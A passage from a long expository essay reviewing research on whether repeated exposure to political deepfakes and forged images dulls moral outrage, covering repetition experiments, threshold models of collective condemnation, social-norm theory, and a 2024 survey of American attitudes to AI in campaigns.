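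A new fake also differs from a repeated report because it is a further offence. A voter who sees a press office post its tenth forgery learns that the office does this habitually, while a reader who sees the same headline twice learns nothing new about its publisher. People often judge habitual offenders more harshly, and courts commonly sentence them more heavily. Someone might react with less emotion to the tenth forgery than to the first and still think the people responsible deserve a heavier penalty. The moral repetition experiments did not test this kind of judgment, because participants judged single acts without any record of the offender's conduct.

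*Moral Desensitization in Digital Contexts*, a preprint, offers indirect evidence that the setting can dull moral reactions to unfamiliar material. The researchers compared people who answered moral dilemmas on Instagram with people who answered them on Qualtrics, a survey platform. The Instagram group found the conduct more acceptable and reported weaker emotions. The researchers suggest that simply being on such a platform can desensitise people. But they compared platforms, not amounts of exposure, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. People might also take any question less seriously on Instagram, even if years of scrolling had not changed them.

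Research on deepfakes has yet to measure whether repeated exposure makes deception seem less wrong. Hashmi and colleagues showed people the same deepfakes twice, but asked them only whether the videos were real or fake. *AI, Deepfakes, and the Normalization of Digital Harm* (Kim and Durcikova, 2026), a research-in-progress paper for an information systems conference, addresses the moral question directly. It draws on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media gradually shapes what people think is normal. On Kim and Durcikova's account, users' emotional and cognitive responses to deepfakes settle into attitudes and beliefs. These lead to desensitisation and moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn, and deepfakes come to seem normal. Kim and Durcikova think young adults are especially vulnerable because their moral and emotional self-control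 is still developing.

The proposal goes well beyond the evidence from repeated headlines, which involved repeated descriptions of the same wrongdoing. It holds that seeing many different deepfakes leads people to accept deepfakes in general. Kim and Durcikova had not yet tested it. The surveys common in cultivation research would have trouble testing it, because people who already find deepfakes amusing are likely to watch more of them. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to watch many deepfakes or none, then ask both groups how wrong it was to make a deepfake that neither had seen.

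## How many exposures it takes, and how long the effect lasts

Most of the moral repetition experiments took place in a single sitting, whereas a voter may see a forged picture over several days, among unrelated messages and news, and not give an opinion on it until the following week. If anger fades during a half-hour session but returns overnight, the laboratory effect has little bearing on politics. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary life in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*.

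### Fifteen days of text messages

Researchers recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk and texted them five headlines a day for 15 days, one every two hours from late morning to evening. Participants replied by rating how interesting each headline was and earned five cents a reply. The headlines being tested were false and described corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. True headlines filled the remaining slots, so everyone received the same number of texts.

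607 people rated 16 of the false headlines on day 16, eight familiar and eight new. They had seen two of the familiar headlines twice, two four times, two eight times and two 16 times, counting the final rating. The researchers rotated the headlines between participants.

Participants rated the wrongdoing in familiar headlines at 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality, compared with 80.85 for new headlines (d_z = 0.12). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of people judged the wrongdoing in familiar headlines more leniently. Similar headlines had produced a gap of about three points in the laboratory, with fewer viewings. Distraction and delay may have weakened the effect, though the experiment did not test that. Only three of the 607 participants guessed that the experiment was about repetition and moral judgment.

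These participants judged the slap, not the publication of a false story about it, and they learned only at the end that the headlines were false. Their experience was therefore more like reading repeated news reports about a forgery than seeing the forgery repeatedly.

Repetition lowered participants' anger by 2.08 points, and each additional point of anger was associated with 0.47 points more condemnation. Anger accounts for about 0.97 of the 1.43-point fall in condemnation that the statistical model estimated. Familiar wrongdoings also seemed less unusual, which accounts for another 0.25 points. As in Effron's earlier experiments, anger could affect judgment or judgment could affect anger.

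The familiar headlines also seemed truer, at 51.12 out of 100 against 47.33. The data weakly suggested that people condemned a wrong less when it seemed real. Pillai and colleagues speculate that this is because people who want to believe the world is just try harder to excuse real wrongs than fictional ones. Their evidence for this is thin, because truth ratings did not reliably predict condemnation once anger and unusualness were taken into account. Given the main result, attack ads that keep repeating an invented accusation may make it slightly more believable but also make the alleged conduct seem slightly less wrong.

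### Why later viewings add less

Pillai and colleagues expected each extra viewing to matter less than the one before, because habituation is usually fastest at the start. An earlier experiment by Effron seemed to contradict this. People became more lenient between the first and second readings, but not measurably so between the second and the sixth. If the later drops are small, however, a study that stops at six readings could easily miss them, so the text-message study went up to 16. The results fitted a logarithmic curve:

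unethicality rating = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(n)

Here n is the number of viewings, and a new headline has n = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Each doubling of n adds 0.69 to ln(n), which lowers the rating by 0.80 × 0.69, or about 0.55 points. Going from eight viewings to 16 therefore has the same effect as going from one to two. This curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a single drop after the first viewing.

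Belief follows a similar curve. Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, had already used the text-message method to show 435 people trivia statements, half of them false. Truth ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of viewings, by the same amount for true and false statements. They describe the slope, 0.251 points on a six-point scale, as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, but the coding they report would make it the gain per doubling. Sixteen viewings added 0.7 points on the first reading and 1.0 on the second. The average gap between true and false statements was 0.93 points, so 16 viewings raised the rating of a false statement by most or all of that amount.

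In the second experiment of Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), 57 people read trivia statements up to 27 times in one sitting and rated their truth a week later. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those read once, 4.78 for those read nine times, 4.72 for 18 times and 4.87 for 27 times. The first reading thus added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52, and the 18 after that added 0.09, which could be chance.

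A logarithm has no ceiling, so in principle belief would keep rising with repetition, although the gains soon become too small to matter. Liking, however, peaks at about 62 exposures, according to a meta-analysis by Montoya that Hassan and Barber cite. They note that belief might also fall if anyone tested it that far. Belief can suffer sooner if people notice an attempt to persuade them. In a study by Koch and Zerback, participants read a newspaper interview that repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. They took the repetition as a sales pitch and trusted the speaker less, which offset the gain in belief. Voters know that campaign ads are meant to persuade them, so the trivia results may overstate the effect of repeating an ad.

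Fazio and colleagues used a computer simulation to study why the curve flattens. The simulation treats memory as a growing list of partial copies of everything a person has read, and a statement feels familiar if it closely matches many items on the list. The simulation reproduced the flattening when each repeat left a poorer copy than the last, as would happen if people paid less attention to what they had already read, but not when every copy was equally good. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve. But if attention is the reason, the flattening may apply only to repeats of the same item, because a new AI image gets fresh attention however many others the viewer has seen.

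### How quickly the effect fades

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had British adults read 64 trivia statements once, sorting them by topic. The same people then rated the truth of a mixture of old and new statements on a seven-point scale immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later, with different statements each time. The researchers analysed data from 567 people, of whom 507 completed every stage.

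| Time since reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Gap | People who rated repeated statements truer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The gap shrank by more than 40% in the first day and by about 80% in a month, but it was still reliably above zero after that month. The decline slowed over time. If the effect had kept fading at the first day's rate, the gap after a week would have been about 0.01, not 0.27. Because the effect fades more slowly later on, a campaign could keep some of the gain in belief with only occasional reminders.

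The pooled studies do not show such a clear decline. Ye and colleagues put the effect at g = 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week, but most of these differences could be due to chance. They compared studies that used different people and materials, whereas Henderson and colleagues varied only the delay. The single month-long experiment is therefore better evidence on fading, though it used trivia that probably mattered little to participants.

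Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on leniency. Pillai's participants gave their ratings a day or more after the last text message, so the effect can last at least a day. The researchers spread some headlines evenly over the fortnight and sent others on consecutive days at the end. They pooled the two schedules instead of comparing them because the closely packed headlines were also the most recent.

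Leniency may not fade at the same rate as belief. Belief in a repeated claim depends largely on familiarity, which wears off, while leniency seems to depend on people becoming less angry, and their anger may return faster or more slowly than familiarity fades. Pillai and colleagues note that people can regain their sensitivity when they meet the same thing in a new setting, so someone who has grown used to a forged picture on her phone might be angry again when a colleague brings it up at work. In Hameleers's experiment, the damage that deepfakes did to politicians' reputations had mostly gone within a week, but reputational damage is also a different response from leniency.

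### Extending the curve to 256 viewings

The table extends the published curve beyond the 16 viewings in the experiment, using the curve's simple formula. It gives a range based on the slope's standard error (0.23).

| Viewings | Doublings | Predicted fall | Range | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.5 | 78.6 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.3 points | 1.5 to 5.2 | 77.5 |
| 256 | 8 | 4.4 points | 1.9 to 6.9 | 76.4 |

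After 256 viewings, the average person would still think the act very wrong. A fall of ten points would take about 270,000 viewings, or ten a day for more than 70 years. Taken at face value, the formula suggests that repeating a single forgery will never make the public indifferent to it.

The extrapolation is weak, though, and could err in either direction. First, the curve may have the wrong shape. Habituated responses typically drop to a floor and stay there, and a curve like that could pass close to the same points up to 16 viewings and then fall no further. The prediction at 256 viewings would then be 2.2 points instead of 4.4. Pillai and colleagues did not report testing such a curve, and Hassan and Barber's truth ratings, which barely moved after nine readings, look rather like it.

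Their participants also saw identical headlines, and few voters will see one picture 256 times. Someone who sees 64 different fakes four times each also has 256 viewings, but the formula predicts a fall of only 1.1 points for each fake, because four viewings are two doublings. The fall would be larger if leniency carried over from one fake to the next, but the experiment did not measure whether it does. In Brady and Effron's experiments, the effect persisted when different outlets reported the same wrongdoing in different words, but the wrongdoing did not change. With varied material, the effect may not level off. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to online content with the same bias can shift opinions and voting preferences by growing amounts. That result concerns persuasion, not tolerance of deception, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying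 the logarithmic formula to a feed of different images.

The participants were also paid to read, and only those who had answered at least half of the texts could take the final survey, so the slope describes people who read most of what they received. Someone scrolling past an image may barely notice it, so 256 glances might dull their anger less than 16 careful readings.

Participants saw the 16-view headlines every day without a break. Political images come in bursts around elections and scandals, and if anger recovers in the quiet months, viewings from the last campaign should count for less than the formula assumes. Participants also received no corrections, angry comments or news of a resignation. In real life, such messages sometimes accompany repeated images, and Brady and Effron found that seeing mass disapproval could offset the dulling effect of repetition. The prediction therefore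 applies to a picture that people see daily, look at attentively and never hear anyone criticise.

### What nobody has measured

The text-message studies lasted just over two weeks, and Henderson's ran for a month but exposed people only once. People who write about numbness worry about exposure to varied AI-made political images over months or years, which no experiment has tested. No one has followed people after such exposure stopped to see whether their anger came back.

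The least is known about people who grow up with these images. An adult in 2026 remembers when people could presume that a realistic picture of an arrest was a photograph, but a ten-year-old may never acquire that expectation. Studies that compare age groups do not address this, because a single survey cannot distinguish a difference caused by upbringing, which would stay with people as they aged, from one caused by age. Henderson and colleagues, for example, estimated that the immediate effect of repetition on belief was 0.76 points at age 50 and 0.59 at age 25, but that after a month it was larger in the younger group (0.18 against 0.11). They suspect that ageing memory is the cause.

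### A panel that could measure it

The missing study is a panel experiment, which would question the same people repeatedly and control what they see. Repeated surveys of the general public can show that attitudes have changed, but cannot show that AI images caused the change.

The researchers would need to recruit people who had seen few such images. On a logarithmic curve, someone who has already seen 200 fakes has to see another 200 for one more doubling, so a year of extra exposure might have no visible effect on heavy users of social media even if the first hundred fakes had dulled them considerably. Participants would then receive a daily selection of political pictures on their phones for a year. A draw would divide them into four groups:

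- One group would see only genuine photographs.
- One would see genuine photographs and soft fakes, such as cartoons and obvious parodies.
- One would see genuine photographs, soft fakes and realistic deepfakes.
- One would see the same mixture as the third group for six months, then only genuine photographs.

The soft-fake group would show whether comfort with harmless fakes extends to real deception, and the group whose exposure stopped halfway would show whether people recover. If that group's anger returned within weeks, the quiet period between campaigns might undo most of the harm. If its anger were still low six months later, the effect would be closer to a lasting change of attitude.

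Every two months, all four groups would see 16 fakes that were new to them and labelled as fake. They would rate how wrong it was to publish each one, how angry it made them and what penalty the publisher deserved. In a separate task they would sort unlabelled pictures into real and fake, so that the researchers could calculate d' and c. The researchers would also assign test pictures to rounds at random, so that improvements in the software would not look like changes in the viewers. At the end, participants would see one shocking forgery and then judge some routine fakes again, to check for dishabituation. Since the tests are themselves exposures, some people in each group would take only the first and last.

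Brady and Effron's published variances give a rough idea of the numbers required. In one of their experiments, the variance between participants was 220 and the remaining variance of a single rating was 644. The average of 16 ratings would therefore have a variance of about 220 + 644/16, or 260. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

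n = 15.7 × 260 / δ²

people. For a difference of two points, close to the predicted effect of seeing one headline 16 times, that is about 1,020. Henderson and colleagues lost about a tenth of their participants in a month. If the panel lost a tenth every month, only 28% would remain after a year, so each group would have to start with about 3,600 people and the whole study with about 14,500. Dropout usually slows after the first few months, and adjusting for each person's starting attitude would reduce the number further, so this is probably an overestimate.

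Even a well-funded experiment would have two problems. Sending thousands of people political deepfakes for a year could mislead them about real politicians. Researchers could use invented politicians instead, but participants might care less about deception involving them. Researchers also could not stop the comparison group from seeing AI images elsewhere, so the experiment would measure only the effect of additional exposure.

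Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up with or without AI-made political images. The closest substitute would be to recruit a new group of 13-year-olds each year, in countries where parties use such images heavily and in countries where they rarely do, and ask each group the same questions at 13, 15 and 17. If each new group's answers differed more from the first group's in the heavy-use countries but not in the others, that would be evidence that growing up with such images matters, although schools and politics would also differ between countries. A group recruited in 2027 would turn 17 in 2031. People who turned 13 before such images were common would be the best comparison group, but they are already too old to recruit at that age.

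## How a shared norm against deception can weaken

A norm against deception depends partly on what people believe about one another. A campaign that dislikes forgery, for example, could start forging pictures because it expects its rivals to. A year-long panel that tracked how angry each participant was about a forged picture would therefore not show whether the public still had the norm.

### What makes a rule a norm

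In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) distinguishes a person's own view of what is right from two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that most of the people who matter to them follow it and think it ought to be followed. She calls the people who matter to a particular decision the reference network.

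A press officer who has a convincing forged picture of a protester ready to post may think that posting it is wrong, expect that other press offices don't post such things, and expect reporters and colleagues to think badly of her if she does. If she would refuse no matter what others did, the rule is a moral one for her. Bicchieri points out that the same rule can be moral for some people and social for others. If it is social for the press officer, her refusal depends on what others do and think. She might then post the picture without changing her opinion of forgery, if she learned that rival offices now post forgeries or that nobody she cares about would mind.

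Disapproval matters partly because it brings sanctions, from slight displeasure to extreme punishment. People do not sanction every failure to do what they think someone should. Friends who think a man should lose weight do not punish him for eating cake, because the advice is for his own good. People feel more entitled to object when conduct harms others. In Bicchieri's example, a latecomer to a cinema queue pays the woman at the front to let him in ahead of her. Everyone behind them feels free to protest because they now have to wait longer. If he swaps places with her instead, many people still dislike the deal but rarely think they have a right to complain. A forged official photograph harms everyone who relies on official pictures, much as the paid queue-jumping harms the people behind. An obvious cartoon is more like the swap, since viewers may find it vulgar but lose nothing by it.

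People can stop following a norm that they all still privately hold. Bicchieri gives the example of reciprocity, which people may stop practising when they no longer expect it of others, even if they still think it should be the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise explains that people's behaviour matches their normative beliefs only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will. Suppose that four campaigns all think deepfakes are wrong, and that each would avoid them as long as the other three did. If each comes to expect the others to use deepfakes, all four will use them, even though a poll of their staff would still find unanimous disapproval.

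People often misjudge what others think. In one form of this mistake, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites the finding that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. *Tempered expectations and hardened divisions a year into the Biden presidency*, a report on a November 2021 survey by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, found that Democrats and Republicans underestimated each other's commitment to democratic norms. Correcting these beliefs had only a modest effect. If the parties misjudge each other's commitment to honesty in the same way, each has a reason to deceive that is based on a false belief about the other.

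### When condemnation needs company

People also look to one another when deciding whether to condemn a deception. A lone critic risks seeming humourless or partisan, and the risk shrinks as others join in. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models decisions of this kind, with riots as the main example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her and she joins in.

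Suppose 100 people all think a forged photograph is wrong, but each has a different threshold, the number of others who must condemn it publicly before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have condemned the forgery. If the person with threshold 0 keeps quiet, no one else's threshold is met and nobody condemns it. An observer would conclude that the public did not care, although the other 99 people disapprove as much as before.

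Condemnation already under way would also unravel. If the person with threshold 0 dropped out, the person who needs 99 others would see only 98 and fall silent. The person who needs 98 would then see only 97 and fall silent too, and so on until no one was left condemning.

Now suppose that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. If one of the two people with threshold 0 falls silent, the other still speaks and brings in both people with threshold 1. The number speaking runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 99, so the crowd loses only the person who fell silent. In Granovetter's notation,

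r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the number speaking at step t and F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to join. For any number L of people who have already spoken, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. In the crowd with one person at each threshold, exactly L + 1 people do, which is the minimum required. If the person who needs 60 others drops out, condemnation stops at 60 people. In the crowd with two people at each threshold, 2(L + 1) people do, at least until everyone has joined.

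Dulling would probably make many people slightly less ready to speak, rather than silencing just one. The table shows what happens if everyone except the first speakers (those with threshold 0) needs more people to speak first than before. It also includes a crowd with ten first speakers, who could be fact-checkers or opposition politicians whose job is to object.

| Thresholds in a crowd of 100 | One first speaker falls silent | Others need 1 more | Others need 2 more | Others need 10 more |
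|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person at each from 0 to 99 | 0 condemn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people at each from 0 to 49 | 99 condemn | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten at 0, two at each from 1 to 45 | 99 condemn | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The smallest amount of dulling in the table silences 99 people in one crowd and nobody in the other two. In the crowd with ten first speakers, thresholds can rise by nine with no visible effect, but a rise of ten silences 90 people. A four-point fall in condemnation like the one Effron and Raj measured could therefore have a large effect or none, depending on how thresholds are distributed.

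A crowd's average readiness to speak is a poor predictor of how many people will speak. Macy and Evtushenko compare a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, whose average is 49.5, with a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1. The second crowd is far more willing on average, yet nobody in it speaks because nobody will go first. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people in 100 end up acting if the standard deviation is a little below 12.2, but nearly all do if it is a little above.

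Chance also affects whether a crowd acts. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they will. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so in just over half of cases at most one person acts. The same public could therefore denounce one forgery and ignore the next without any change in its members' views, which makes a single ignored forgery weak evidence that the norm has gone.

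People also pay more attention to their friends. Suppose a woman will condemn a forgery once half of a crowd of 100 has, but she counts the 20 people in it who are her friends twice. If 50 people have condemned it and only five of them are her friends, she perceives the share as 55 out of 120, or 46%, and stays silent. Friendships often follow party lines, so supporters of the party that made a forgery might stay silent even when half the public has objected.

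Granovetter's people act with perfect consistency, which makes his crowds more fragile than real ones are likely to be. Macy and Evtushenko let people deviate a little from their thresholds, so that the chance of acting at each step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

where T is a person's threshold and L the number already acting, both as percentages of the group. Someone with a threshold of 10 then has a 12% chance of speaking first. The researchers simulated groups of 100 with thresholds close to Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With the small random deviations, all of them did within about 25 steps. Groups of ten remained unpredictable.

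A large public that is fairly ready to object will therefore usually happen to include someone willing to object first. One person's silence could matter much more in a newsroom, a party's leadership or a press office. Nobody has measured people's thresholds for condemning political deception, and a newspaper's front page presumably encourages more people to object than a stranger's comment does. The model shows what could happen to the norm, but not how close the norm is to a tipping point.

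### News about what other people think

Expectations can change much faster than feelings, because a single piece of news can alter them. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with xenophobic views. Between August and October 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county, while Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. They could therefore truthfully tell some participants that Clinton had won locally and others that Trump had.

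They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation, at no personal cost, to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which seeks to reduce immigration. They told half the participants that the results would appear online only as percentages. They told the other half that their individual decisions would appear on a website for all the Pittsburgh participants, and hinted that names might appear too, though none did.

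Among people who had read that Clinton won, 30% donated when they expected anonymity but only 20% when they expected others to see. Among those who had read that Trump won, the figures were 31% and 33%. The news about Trump raised the share who donated visibly by 13 percentage points and barely changed the share who donated anonymously. It also raised participants' average estimate of how many Pittsburgh voters agreed with an anti-immigrant statement, from 43% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the news made people who were already xenophobic more comfortable showing it, but did not make people more xenophobic.

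In their second experiment, which was about sanctions and took place in November 2018, 1,830 people who identified as Democrats each divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The researchers told participants whether Trump or Clinton had won in the donor's area, and whether the donor had expected others to see the donation decision.

| | Clinton won, anonymous | Clinton won, visible | Trump won, anonymous | Trump won, visible |
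|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who donated | 30% | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| Average sum Democrats gave a donor | $0.78 | $0.81 | $0.78 | $0.88 |
| Democrats who gave a donor nothing | 18% | 21% | 22% | 8% |

The Democrats were most generous to people who had donated visibly in an area Trump had won. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that such a donor might only have been trying to fit in, so the donation revealed less about his real views. The difference in average sums between the two groups with visible donations is borderline (p = .051), but the fall in the share giving nothing, from 21% to 8%, is clear. The Democrats had learned something that made one person's conduct easier to excuse, but nothing that made xenophobia seem better.

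The same reasoning could protect people who post forgeries. If deepfakes became normal in campaigns, a voter might blame a junior staff member less for making one, because the job seemed to require it. But the comparison with xenophobia is limited, because many people hide anti-immigrant opinions, while few secretly think that deceiving the public is good. Learning that forgery is acceptable would mostly embolden people who gain from it and have held back for fear of the reaction, such as campaign staff.

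Christian Crandall and colleagues studied changes in what people considered acceptable around the 2016 election. Pacific Standard's *Trump's Election Made Bigotry More Acceptable* reports that both Trump and Clinton supporters thought it more acceptable after the election to express negative feelings about the groups Trump had targeted, while their answers about other groups hardly changed. Yet people's own prejudice towards the targeted groups, at least as far as they were willing to report it, had fallen even as they perceived a weaker norm against expressing it.

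Crandall's laboratory repeated the study around the 2024 election in *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* that 362 students at a Midwestern university answered in September and October, and a different 261 in mid-November. Each rated 60 of 128 social groups on how acceptable it was to feel negatively about them and how they themselves felt about each group. Another 188 people rated how harshly Trump had spoken about each group.

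Most ratings hardly changed. Within the small changes, harsher rhetoric about a group predicted a greater rise in the perceived acceptability of prejudice against it, as in 2016. This time it also predicted a rise in the students' own prejudice, equally among those who leaned Democratic and those who leaned Republican. Crandall's group had suggested that the surprising election result in 2016 made people feel unprejudiced compared with the rest of the country. The pattern may have differed in 2024 because the result was less surprising.

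The study compared different students a few weeks apart and had no control group that missed the election, so other events could have contributed. Crandall also told Dolan that attitudes are hard to change but much easier to create, especially where people have little opinion. That could apply to synthetic media. Most people have firm views about lying but may not have settled views on whether a press office may alter a face in a genuine photograph, and a prominent example could help form those views.

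### What leaders do to their supporters

Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, studied how a leader's statements affect the norm that losers accept election results. They ran a four-wave panel on Mechanical Turk from 7 to 24 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. In the second wave, 2,151 people read 20 of Trump's real tweets, and most of them read 20 more in the third. Each time, 10 of the tweets were ordinary ones that everyone saw. The other 10 attacked the integrity of elections, broke other democratic norms, or were also ordinary, depending on the participant's assigned group.

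The tweets attacking elections had no average effect on trust in elections (−0.001 standard deviations) because two opposite changes canceled out. Trust fell by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of Trump's performance, who made up 31.6% of the sample, and rose by 0.11 among those who disapproved. In an evenly divided electorate, the same changes would lower average trust by about 0.07.

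Approvers also became more convinced that elections were rigged, by 0.24 points on a six-point scale. In the second wave they were less willing to accept election results peacefully, but not over the study as a whole. The tweets had no measurable effect on anyone's support for political violence or for democracy in general.

These were changes in the beliefs people reported to researchers, whereas the Pittsburgh experiment changed only what people would do when others could see. Clayton's participants had also read direct claims about elections, which could have persuaded them. A forged photograph rarely comes with an argument that forgery is acceptable. The nearest equivalent is an official's defence of the forgery as a joke, which supporters are probably the most likely to accept.

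### Slow dulling and sudden signals

A norm against deception could weaken because repeated deception dulls people's anger, or because a prominent person breaks the norm and so changes what everyone expects. Clayton and colleagues tested both possibilities, which they called desensitisation and normalisation.

In the test for normalisation, participants were asked how accurately the statement that presidential candidates accept narrow defeats described American politics. The tweets did not change their answers. This is a narrow test, because the question was about how candidates generally behave, not what people would now approve of.

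To measure desensitisation, the researchers asked people how angry the tweets made them. Anger at norm-breaking tweets fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a four-point scale between the second and third waves. In the last wave, everyone read new tweets attacking the election. Those who had earlier read norm-breaking tweets reported 0.14 to 0.16 points less anger than those who had read only ordinary ones, a difference of about 5% of the scale's length.

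That comparison is valuable because, unlike the experiments on repeated headlines, it includes people whose reactions were still fresh. It suggests that seeing some violations can dull a person's reactions to others she has not seen. But the overall differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. All the tweets also came from one man, so the result provides little evidence about whether people who have grown used to his conduct would react less to somebody else's. Clayton and colleagues consider desensitisation the likelier result of repeated exposure, but call their evidence inconclusive.

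Dulling and signalling should weaken the norm over time in different ways. Pillai and colleagues found that later viewings lower condemnation less than earlier ones, so dulling should show up as a slow decline that flattens out. Signalling should produce little change before the event that sends the signal and a sharp change right after it. Bursztyn and colleagues ran a donation experiment in the weeks around the 2016 election, similar to their later Pittsburgh study. Before the election, participants were less willing to donate to a xenophobic organisation when a surveyor could see their decision, but this difference had disappeared by the week after Trump's victory.

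Dulling also affects only people who have seen the images, while a signal can reach anyone who hears about the event. A break from the images might restore a dulled response, but it would not change the mind of someone who has learned that forgery goes unpunished. News of a resignation might. Anonymous answers should help distinguish the two, because dulling makes a forgery seem less wrong even in private, whereas a signal can at first change only what people say in public. Bursztyn and colleagues caution that private views may change later, as people hear opinions that others used to keep to themselves.

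Slow dulling can also make public criticism fall suddenly, so a sudden fall does not prove there was a signal. In the crowd with ten first speakers, dulling has no visible effect until thresholds have risen by ten, and then nearly everyone goes quiet at once. A researcher who counted only critical posts would see a collapse and might look for the event that caused it. To find the cause, she would need to have asked people all along how wrong they thought forgery was and how many others they thought agreed.

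The altered arrest photograph could have weakened any expectation that official accounts don't publish forgeries, because other press offices learned that the White House would publish one and, when challenged, promise more memes. But the critical coverage showed that many people still thought the picture was wrong. On Bicchieri's definition, a person follows a social norm only if she expects others to follow it and expects them to think she should. A press officer whose restraint was conditional might therefore give it up even if she knew that the public disapproved. However, a single post reveals much less about public opinion than an election does, and nobody surveyed press officers before and after it.

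### When violations provoke a defence

Breaking a norm openly can also lead people to defend it. Daniel Hopkins and Samantha Washington surveyed a panel of Americans 13 times between 2008 and 2018. According to the abstract on MindBlog (2019), white Americans' expressed prejudice against Black and Hispanic people fell after the 2016 campaign and election by most measures, and the researchers could rule out even small increases. They compare the reaction to a thermostat, with opinion moving against the president's rhetoric.

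The rise in trust among Trump's critics in Clayton's experiment fits this pattern. Dolan (2023) describes a later experiment with Trump's tweets that also fits. Norm-violating rhetoric made his supporters less committed to political equality and may have made people who disapproved of him more committed to the rule of law. Open criticism can also support a norm by letting people know that others object, as in the infamy inference.

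Supporters may not join in defending the norm, though. Jardina and Piston surveyed white Americans before and after the 2016 election and found that Trump supporters described Black people in more dehumanising terms afterwards. A population can become less prejudiced on average while part of it becomes more prejudiced. Similarly, each party's supporters could condemn the other side's forgeries more loudly while excusing their own. Clayton and colleagues cite earlier research showing that partisans worry less about violations that help their side. A campaign that listens mainly to its own supporters could then face less pressure, even if total criticism had risen.

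A norm can also weaken among the few people who matter most while nearly everyone else still holds it. Reported hate crimes in the United States rose by about 17% in 2017, from 6,121 incidents to 7,175, while Hopkins and Washington found that prejudice was falling. Their explanation, reported in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), is that such crimes probably reflect changes among a small group of highly prejudiced people. Political forgery needs even fewer participants. If millions of voters became stricter about deception while a dozen large accounts stopped worrying about it, surveys would show a stronger norm even though people were seeing more forgeries.

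## Whether the public still objects, and whether objecting costs the deceiver anything

Most Americans say it is wrong for campaigns to deceive voters with AI. That opinion does not hurt a campaign unless the people who hold it also think worse of the campaign, withhold votes or money, or persuade others to do so. Researchers tested some of these effects in 2024, before AI images had become routine in American politics, and pollsters have since asked about the images themselves.

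### What Americans called a violation in 2024

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, report three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans. The first was a survey of 1,199 people from 4 to 7 April 2024. Each person read short descriptions of nine of the study's fifteen campaign uses of AI: three that deceive voters, three that help reach voters and three that help run the campaign. They rated how far each use violated the norms of campaigning on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share who answered above the midpoint for eight of the fifteen uses.

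| Use of AI | Called it a norm violation |
|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 70% |
| Deepfakes that promote the campaign's own candidate | 69% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | 68% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 64% |
| Automated conversations, for example with volunteers | 64% |
| Harmless deepfakes | 57% |
| Writing campaign text | 55% |
| Deciding where to put resources | 48% |

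On average, 67% of respondents objected to the five deceptive uses and 56% to the ten others, so deception added about 11 points to a general dislike of campaigns using AI. News coverage may explain some of that dislike. Jungherr and colleagues examined 3,333 articles about AI in American elections and found that 64% dealt with deception and 9% with running campaigns or reaching voters. People who hear about political AI mainly through stories about deception may suspect the harmless uses too.

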